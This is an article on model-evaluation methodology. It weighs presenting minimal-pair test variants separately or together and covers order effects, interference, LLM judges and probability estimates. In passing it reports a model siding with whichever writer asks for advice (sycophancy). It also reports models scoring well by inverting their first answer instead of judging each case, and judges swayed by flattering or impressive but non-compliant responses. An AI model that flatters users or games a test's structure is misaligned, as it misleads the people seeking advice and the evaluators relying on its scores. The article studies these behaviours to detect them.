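Suppose that a model, asked separately, gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on the "yes" variant and 0.3 on the "no" variant. It gets 70% of items and 49% of pairs right. Now suppose that both variants are in one conversation and the first answer moves the log-odds of the second by half the coupling. (The coupling is only the distance between the two conversations, so the equal split is an assumption.)

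When the "yes" variant comes first, the model correctly says "yes" 70% of the time. With a coupling of −1, that answer lowers the log-odds of a second "yes" from −0.85 to −1.35, which raises the probability of a correct "no" from 70% to 79%. The pair score is 0.70 × 0.79, or 56%. With a coupling of +1, the probability of a correct "no" falls to 59% and the pair score to 41%. The results are the same with the "no" variant first.

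| Coupling | Items right | Both right | Same answer twice | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 64.1% | 32.3% | 63.6% | 4.1% |
| +1 | 67.4% | 41.0% | 52.8% | 6.2% |
| 0 | 70.0% | 49.0% | 42.0% | 9.0% |
| −1 | 71.6% | 55.6% | 32.0% | 12.4% |
| −2 | 72.2% | 60.5% | 23.4% | 16.1% |

A coupling of 1 in either direction changes the probability of the second "yes" by 21 points here, which is near the top of the range for all but one of Armstrong's models. The model's ability to judge the second variant is the same in every row, so the whole difference comes from its first answer and requires no reasoning about the second variant. The pair score changes much more than item accuracy because a push towards the opposite answer mostly turns repeated answers into complete pairs.

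When the model strongly favors one answer, its first answer can change the second in all such pairs or in none. The shopping records in the first section had "yes" probabilities of 0.86 and 0.84, so the model answered "yes" to both. If the first "yes" lowered the log-odds of a second "yes" by 1, the second answer would still be "yes". If it lowered them by 2, the second answer would be "no" whichever record came second. With the records in random order, the model would then get half of such pairs right instead of none.

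Models also show defaults like this on less artificial questions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes models that, when asked separately whether they approve of an action and whether they oppose it, answer "yes" to both or "no" to both. In a single conversation, a tendency to avoid repeating the first answer could produce "yes, I approve" followed by "no, I don't oppose it". That would look like a settled view, though the separate answers show none.

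In Armstrong's results, the coupling tended to be more positive when the two questions, measured separately, had more similar directions. Two variants that differ by a word probably have very similar directions, which suggests that the model would tend to repeat its first answer, lowering the pair score. But the coupling was mostly negative in the instruction-tuned models, and in at least one of them it depended on the system prompt, so it would have to be measured on minimal pairs.

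### Changing the order of the questions

People's answers also depend on what they have just been asked. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a 1997 Gallup poll about whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Among people asked about Clinton first, 50% said he was honest and 60% said Gore was. In the other order, the figures were 57% for Clinton and 68% for Gore. Yet the probability that someone answered differently about the two men hardly changed, at 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other. Other researchers have found roughly the same pattern in 72 sets of human data.

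Kang tested whether it also holds for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model whose coupling changed sign in Armstrong's study. For each of 18 pairs of questions, Kang put each possible first answer into the conversation, recorded the model's probabilities for the second answer, and weighted them by the model's probability of giving that first answer. Kang then repeated this with the questions in the opposite order.

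In 14 of the 18 pairs, the order of the questions changed the probabilities of "yes" (or the equivalent option) by at least 30 percentage points in total across the two questions. In the other four, the total was under three points. The probability that the two answers differed changed by more than 30 points in nine pairs. A model has to give different answers to get a minimal pair right, and here the order alone often decided whether it did.

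Many of these changes were nearly complete switches from one answer to the other, since the model put more than 99% on one option at most of the measured points in 17 of the 18 pairs. In one of the 13 pairs that labelled the answers A and B, swapping the letters changed the total order effect from 156 points to 5. Kang's study was a pilot with one small model, and Kang doesn't generalise from it to other models, although Armstrong cites it for measuring order effects "at scale".

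Simulated surveys provide broader evidence. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) put a whole questionnaire into one prompt and found that up to 32% of the simulated people changed their answer to a question when its position was randomised. Up to 14% changed their answer between repeated runs in a fixed order, so chance explains some of the changes but probably not all. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that the order of questions about nearby and distant housing shifted the results for four open models, while the shift for people was indistinguishable from zero. The study didn't compare the models with people directly, so it doesn't establish that the models were more sensitive to question order.

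Even in surveys, where dependence between answers can be welcome, it may reduce accuracy on individual questions. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), answering in sequence reproduced the relationships between people's answers better than training on single questions did, but it usually matched the answers to each question less well.

### Interference and help from other problems

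Other questions in the prompt can also change how well a model performs, even when their answers are unrelated. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models several problems in one prompt, with every problem appearing in every position. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, fell from 82% to an average of 52% with two to five problems per prompt. But on easy school problems, it stayed at 96% with three to twelve per prompt.

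*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause. The researchers combined problems that a model had solved in all three attempts when given each one alone. Claude Opus 5 scored about seven percentage points lower on difficult science questions when it received ten at once. In the open models, where the researchers could measure the reasoning on each problem, its length shrank by roughly the same factor for long and short problems. With k problems in the prompt, the typical factor was about k^−0.54, which leaves 29% of the usual reasoning for each of ten problems. Extending the formula to two problems, fewer than they tested, gives 69%.

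Performance fell most on problems that needed long reasoning, and it did not fall on two sets of questions that needed little. Showing a minimal pair together may therefore do no harm if the variants are short sentences, but it could lower performance more if they are long functions.

Interference can also come from the content of the other problems. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) gave models guidance for solving 90 competition problems. When the prompt contained the guidance for all 90 problems instead of only the one being solved, the models solved 8 to 18 fewer problems because they used ideas meant for other problems. Minimal pairs seem especially prone to such mix-ups because their two variants are nearly identical.

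Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, found instead that asking questions together improved accuracy. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 on 13 benchmarks, and average accuracy rose from 75.0% with single questions to 78.2% with 15 similar questions per prompt. They attribute the gain mainly to the models copying useful patterns from earlier answers, such as a consistent format, and less often reasoning in circles until they ran out of time or space without answering.

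The second reason partly reconciles this result with the losses Li and colleagues found. Srivastava and colleagues counted an unfinished answer as wrong, so a shared prompt could raise the score by ending reasoning that had already reached the right answer. Li and colleagues attribute their losses to reasoning that became too short for the problems that needed the most. But overly short reasoning doesn't explain all the interference. Pan and colleagues name needlessly long reasoning as a key cause of the losses in their tests, where models trained to reason concisely kept more of their accuracy.

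The average gain that Srivastava and colleagues report would also be about a quarter smaller without DeepSeek-R1's jump from 71% to 97% on one benchmark, where o1 went from 70% to 71%.

When a model sees both variants of a minimal pair in one prompt, it can exploit the fact that their answers are opposite, and the pair score can then hide interference between the two questions. Suppose a model gets 75% of variants right when it sees them separately. If the results are independent, it gets both variants right in 56% of pairs, which is its pair score. Now suppose that a shared prompt lowers its accuracy on the first variant to 65%, and that it answers the second by inverting its first answer. Its accuracy across all variants falls to 65%, but its pair score rises to 65%.

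## Choosing and running the right presentation

A joint pair score can rise while the judgements behind it get worse, so a tester has to decide what the score should show before choosing a presentation. Testers should ask the variants separately if any of these is true:

- They want to claim that the model judges each case correctly by itself. A joint answer can't support this claim, because the other variant may have supplied part of the answer.
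- The model will meet one case at a time in use. A program that screens loan applications doesn't normally receive a second application that is identical except for one figure.
- They are using the pair score to expose a default answer.

Test designers should show the variants together if the model's real task is a comparison, such as ranking two drafts of a letter or reviewing a code change. Separate questions would withhold information the model will have in actual use, and penalise it for misplacing a threshold it will never need.

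An experiment on flattery shows why test variants must be presented separately to expose a model's default. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used 1,000 pairs of first-person accounts of a conflict. In each pair, one account came from a Reddit user whom other users had judged not to be at fault, and the other told the same story from the opposing side. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other account the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. The model had to say whether the writer was at fault. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accessed through its API, judged neither writer to be at fault in 82.3% of pairs.

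If the model had seen both accounts in a single conversation, it could have recognised the same quarrel and blamed one of the two people, which would have hidden its habit of siding with the writer. That habit would still affect people who ask for advice, because they usually give only their own side.

### Running an independent test

1. Fix the wording of the question, the permitted answers and the model's settings, and use the same ones for both variants.
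2. Put each variant in a fresh context. A new message in the same conversation isn't enough.
3. Switch off memory and anything else that adapts the system between items.
4. Keep each variant out of its twin's worked examples, and keep both out of the training data.
5. Store each answer under a pair number and join the answers only at scoring.
6. Report how many pairs had both answers right, the same answer twice, or the two answers reversed.

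The prompt's wording can move a judge's threshold for accepting an answer, and so change its leniency. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models decide whether answers to 600 questions were correct. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Accuracy rarely changed much. A pair score would probably have changed more than accuracy, since it is more sensitive to the threshold.

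Klem and Peters sent every prompt as an independent request and matched the answers by number afterwards. They also tested the public chat websites, where companies may add hidden instructions or memory, and opened a new conversation for each prompt. On the websites, DeepSeek cleared both writers in only 43% of pairs. A new conversation may still draw on memory from earlier ones, so a tester who uses a chat website should also turn memory off. Even then, the result applies only to the version of the product the tester used.

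Worked examples can easily include a question's twin by accident. If a test has 100 pairs and each prompt includes five solved examples drawn at random from the other 199 items, the twin will be among them about 2.5% of the time. If the software instead chooses the examples most similar to the question, it will include the twin and its answer nearly every time.

A judge that is tested on twins separately can still be trained on other pairs. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that trained on single items and on pairs built from them, but received only single items in testing and use. Adding the pairs raised its macro-F1, which averages F1 over the possible verdicts, by 2.5 points to 90.4. The test is still independent, provided that no test item or its twin was in the training data.

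Presentation is still independent when a grader sees both answers, as long as the model being tested never sees both questions together. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), models received 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, with each request in its own short exchange. A grading model then read each pair of responses together and rated how even-handed they were.

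The grader can still make mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. One remedy would be to have the grader check each response against its own request before comparing the two. If the answers are fixed labels, a script can join them and the problem doesn't arise.

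### Making a joint test more informative

A joint test reveals more if the tester follows these rules:

- Show every pair in both orders.
- Add pairs that differ just as slightly but have the same correct answer.
- Allow "both" and "neither".
- Use more than two labels if the subject permits it.
- Don't say that the two answers differ.

A fixed order can reward a model for its position bias. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of model responses. Excluding ties, people preferred the response labelled A in 58% to 64% of judgements on every criterion except safety. A judge that always chose A would therefore beat guessing without reading the responses. The researchers also ran the pairs in reverse order to measure position bias.

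Averaging over the two orders removes the unfair advantage but hides the bias. A model that always chooses A gets every pair right in one order and none in the other, so it averages 50%, the same as guessing. Testers should also report how often the verdict changed with the order.

Allowing a tie doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four models pairs of responses that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well but differed in style, such as how assertive they sounded. The prompt asked only about the formatting and offered a tie. The models chose the tie in 2.4% to 7.3% of cases. When they scored the responses separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases.

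A model that doesn't declare ties will fail same-answer pairs even if it hasn't derived one answer from the other. Asking for a label on each variant is safer than asking which one is better, because the model can give the same label twice without having to choose a separate option for ties.

### How same-answer pairs expose inversion

Suppose a joint test has 100 pairs. The two variants have different correct answers in 70 pairs and the same answer in 30. Every test-taker below knows the answer to 60% of variants and guesses the rest, so it would get 80% of single variants right. Knowing one answer in a pair is independent of knowing the other.

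| How the test-taker answers | Different-answer pairs right, out of 70 | Same-answer pairs right, out of 30 | Overall pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each variant by itself | 45 | 19 | 64% |
| Always inverts its first answer | 56 | 0 | 56% |
| Inverts only when it doesn't know an answer | 64 | 11 | 75% |
| Always repeats its first answer | 0 | 24 | 24% |

Always giving the two variants opposite answers gets every same-answer pair wrong, because one of the two answers must be wrong. Without the 30 extra pairs, this policy would look better than the test-taker who judges each variant.

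The overall score isn't enough to catch inversion. Suppose a test-taker gets a share *a* of single variants right, and both variants have the same answer in a share *s* of the pairs. The test-taker would get *a*(1 − *s*) of the pairs right by always inverting and *a*² by judging each variant, so inverting is worse only when *a* is greater than 1 − *s*. With 30% same-answer pairs, a test-taker who gets 60% of single variants right would score 42% by inverting and 36% by judging each variant.

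The more selective policy in the third row has the highest overall score, but it gets 92% of the different-answer pairs right and only 36% of the same-answer pairs. The test-taker who judges each variant gets 64% of each kind right. Testers should report scores for the two kinds of pair separately, because the gap between them shows the shortcut.

If 30% of pairs have the same answer for both variants, the test can expose inversion but doesn't make it useless. A model that can answer only one variant would still get the other right 70% of the time by assuming that the answers differ. With 50% same-answer pairs, that assumption is no better than guessing. Including same-answer pairs has the same effect as letting students reuse answers in a matching exercise.

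The extra same-answer pairs must look like the others. If they differed only in a variable name, a model could recognise them by the kind of edit. In the shopping test, a total of 500.83 kronor could become 500.81, which is also within the limit. In a code test, the second version could add a plausible length check that doesn't fix the flaw. About half of these pairs should have "yes" as both answers and half "no", so that a default answer doesn't earn extra credit.

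### A paired test with three labels

A third label can block the elimination shortcut in at least one direction. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) presents 49 pairs in which the evidence is word-for-word identical but the causal question differs. In one example, two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before one group received a treatment. Those similar trends support comparing the groups' later sixth-grade results, but they don't address a question about ninth-grade results.

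In each pair, the correct label is "Favors" or "Challenges" for the question that the evidence addresses, and "Wrong Target" for the other question. A fourth option, "Unresolved", was never correct in the main test. Someone who knows this structure and has labelled one question "Favors" can label the other "Wrong Target" without reading it. But someone who labels the "Wrong Target" question first still has to work out whether the evidence favors or challenges the other claim. If both questions appeared together, someone who knew the structure but guessed at random would get 25% of pairs right, compared with 50% for an ordinary two-label pair.

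In practice, the protection would be weaker because the wording of the evidence often suggests whether it is favorable or unfavorable to a claim. A model that could infer this perfectly from the wording would be back at 50%. Adding pairs in which the evidence addresses both questions, or neither, would help.

Kong and Li avoided the elimination shortcut by giving the models each prompt separately, then trained a probe to predict the label from each model's activations. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was right on 30 of the 49 questions that the evidence addressed and 37 of the 49 that it didn't. It got both questions right in 21 pairs, though those totals alone would allow anything from 18 to 30. Of the 28 pairs it failed, it got both questions wrong in only three and missed just one question in the other 25.

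The model's highest-scoring answers were correct for only four pairs. As Kong and Li acknowledge, the probe's result is therefore evidence about the activations, not the model's answers.

The researchers' handling of related items is a good pattern for other tests. The probe's training set contained 144 prompts from 18 scenarios. When they split that set to choose settings on one part and check them on the other, they kept all the prompts from a scenario in the same part. They also calculated uncertainty by resampling whole pairs. Treating paired items as unrelated could make the result look more or less certain than it is.

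### Grading two responses together

Some of the best evidence for joint presentation comes from tests of models as judges of other models' writing. The judge sees one response at a time in pointwise grading and two together in pairwise grading. These responses usually aren't minimal pairs, because they can differ in many ways, but the choice between showing them separately or together is the same.

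In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) had eight models grade responses in 47 language varieties from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency and tone. In the pairwise condition, the model saw two responses to one prompt and graded each one. Every model's macro-F1 was higher than when it graded responses separately, by 6.3 to 12.4 points. Qwen3-4B gained the most, from 23.1 to 35.5. Elimination can't explain these gains, because the models could give both responses the same grade.

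Every model graded better with two responses and no scoring guide than with one response and a detailed guide. A second response also helped more than three graded examples in the prompt. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that the second response gives the model a reference point for its grade, and they recommend pairwise grading even when only one response needs a grade.

That recommendation calls for caution because the human graders who supplied the reference grades also saw the two responses together. If seeing a better response makes people mark the other one down, a model that also sees both will agree with them more often. Part of the gain may therefore come from matching the human grading conditions. Human grades for responses shown one at a time would help settle this.

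Joint presentation is easier to justify when the task is to choose between answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared the two methods on 7,000 pairs of candidate answers. Separate scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, partly because the judge used only about 20 different values. When the judge saw both answers, ties fell to 3.9%, and the share of correct choices, apparently counting a tie as half right, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. Much of the gain came from pairs where one answer was better but the separate scores had tied. A finer score, such as one calculated from the model's probabilities, might have judged some of those pairs correctly without showing the answers together.

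Multiple-choice questions can also require showing the options together. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) report that their method, which shows the model all the options, got 81.4% of items right on JevBench, while a system that used the same underlying model but scored each option in isolation got 76.2%. They point out that isolated scoring has trouble with questions about the closest match and with options such as "none of the above", which depend on the other options.

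### When comparison makes a judge worse

Seeing two responses together can also draw a judge's attention to the wrong difference. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested model judges on ordinary responses and on pairs in which one response looked impressive but failed to follow the instructions. The table shows the percentage of human preferences that each of two judges matched.

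| Judge | Ordinary, graded singly | Ordinary, graded together | Deceptive, graded singly | Deceptive, graded together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

On the deceptive pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than guessing when it saw both responses, usually preferring the bad one. GPT-4o lost only two points. These models are old, and the comparison between the two datasets isn't entirely fair to single grading. Jeong and colleagues used a finer score, calculated from probabilities, for the deceptive pairs but a whole-number score for the ordinary ones, so ties may explain part of the poor single-grading results on ordinary responses.

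In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts that Jeong and colleagues examined, the judge model's explanation correctly described what was wrong with the worse response. They then had the model reason about each response in a separate context before comparing the two. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the deceptive pairs to 54.2% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%, but barely changed GPT-4o's. On ordinary responses, GPT-4o-mini's score fell by three points. The method is worth trying when a task requires a comparison but the items contain tempting distractions.

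Tripathi and colleagues measured the effect of distractions by making the response that a judge had ranked lower more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores. That is strong evidence that pairwise verdicts are easier to manipulate, although a coarse score can also look stable because it misses small differences of every kind.

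Forced choices can create a preference where there is hardly any. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave the two sets of responses average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. The same models still picked winners when they compared the responses directly, and their choices often changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. Repeating each comparison and reporting how often each side wins would show these near-ties.

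Neither showing variants together nor grading them separately is always better. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the two methods in agreement with human judgements. When grading separately, many models gave every reply the same score, so their scores couldn't show which reply was better. But when models varied their scores, separate grading was sometimes clearly better.

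These results fit together if comparing two items amplifies their most noticeable difference, whether or not it is relevant. Minimal pairs would then be unusually well suited to joint presentation, because they lack most irrelevant differences and keep the one that determines the answer. A high joint score on minimal pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model can compare two ordinary drafts, which differ in length, tone and much else.

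### Estimates that have to add up

A rule that links two answers can affect numerical estimates as well as labels. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked four models for the probabilities of three options, exactly one of which had to be true. Jhang compared three methods and rescaled every set of answers to total 100%.

| How the model gave its estimates | Average error before rescaling | Average error after rescaling | Most probable option identified |
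|---|---|---|---|
| Together, with an instruction to total 100% | 9.05 points | 8.67 points | 77.7% |
| Together, without that instruction | 7.63 points | 7.40 points | 81.6% |
| In separate calls | 8.44 points | 6.96 points | 80.1% |

Dropping the instruction reduced the error after rescaling by 1.27 points, though the uncertainty range came very close to zero. Separate calls had the lowest error, but their advantage over the unconstrained joint answers was too small to distinguish from chance. There were also no statistically clear differences in identifying the most probable option. Jhang therefore treats the reduction from dropping the instruction as a local numerical improvement, with no confirmed gain in accuracy.

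One possible reason for the extra error is elimination, where the model gets the last probability by subtracting the others from 100%. Suppose the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, and a model estimates the first at 60% and the second at 30%. If it subtracts to get the third, the whole 10-point mistake carries over and the third answer becomes 10%, for an average error of 6.7 points. If it instead estimates the third independently at 20%, the three answers add up to 110%. Rescaling spreads the correction over all three, giving about 55%, 27% and 18%, with an average error of 3 points.

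This can't be the full explanation, because the models didn't follow the instruction exactly. When Jhang asked for answers that added up to 100%, they totalled 102.6% on average, which was further off than with either of the other methods. Still, the results favor having a script apply the rule after the model answers. Rescaling helped the separate estimates most, lowering their error by about 1.5 points.

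Showing related statements together can make answers more consistent. In another of Jhang's experiments, a character sketch says that Tomasz spends his weekends watching birds. He can't be more likely to drive a truck and belong to a birdwatching club than to drive a truck. Jhang measured how far the model's estimate of the first probability exceeded its estimate of the second. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, this excess was 2.3 to 3.4 points lower, on average, when the model estimated the probabilities together.

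These differences were smaller than the five points Jhang had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest. They also don't show whether the models noticed the logical rule or were simply more consistent within one answer. But they mean that consistent joint estimates are poor evidence that a model's separate estimates would be consistent.

### Comparing joint and independent results

A tester who can run both presentations should use the same model, items and settings for each, which would avoid the uncertainties in comparing PrimeVul's two sets of results. The table assumes that the joint test shows each pair in both orders and includes same-answer pairs. "High" and "low" describe pair scores relative to the chance level for each test.

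| Asked separately | Together, different answers | Together, same answer | What the results imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The model can judge single cases, and seeing both variants does no harm. |
| High | High | Low | The model can judge single cases, but it tends to assume that answers differ when it sees two similar items. |
| High | Low | High | The model can judge single cases, but it probably repeats its first answer when both are in one context. |
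| High | Low | Low | The shared prompt interferes with judgements that the model can make alone. |
| Low | High | High | The model succeeds by comparing the variants. This supports using it for comparisons, but not for single cases. A default answer or missing information may explain the failure apart. |
| Low | High | Low | Elimination or inversion may account for much of the success together, so the joint score isn't good evidence of either ability. |
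| Low | Low | High | The model probably has a default answer or repeats itself. Comparing its probabilities for the separate variants may still reveal some ability. |
| Low | Low | Low | Neither test gives evidence of the ability. If most different-answer pairs are reversed in both orders, the model may be following a misleading cue. |
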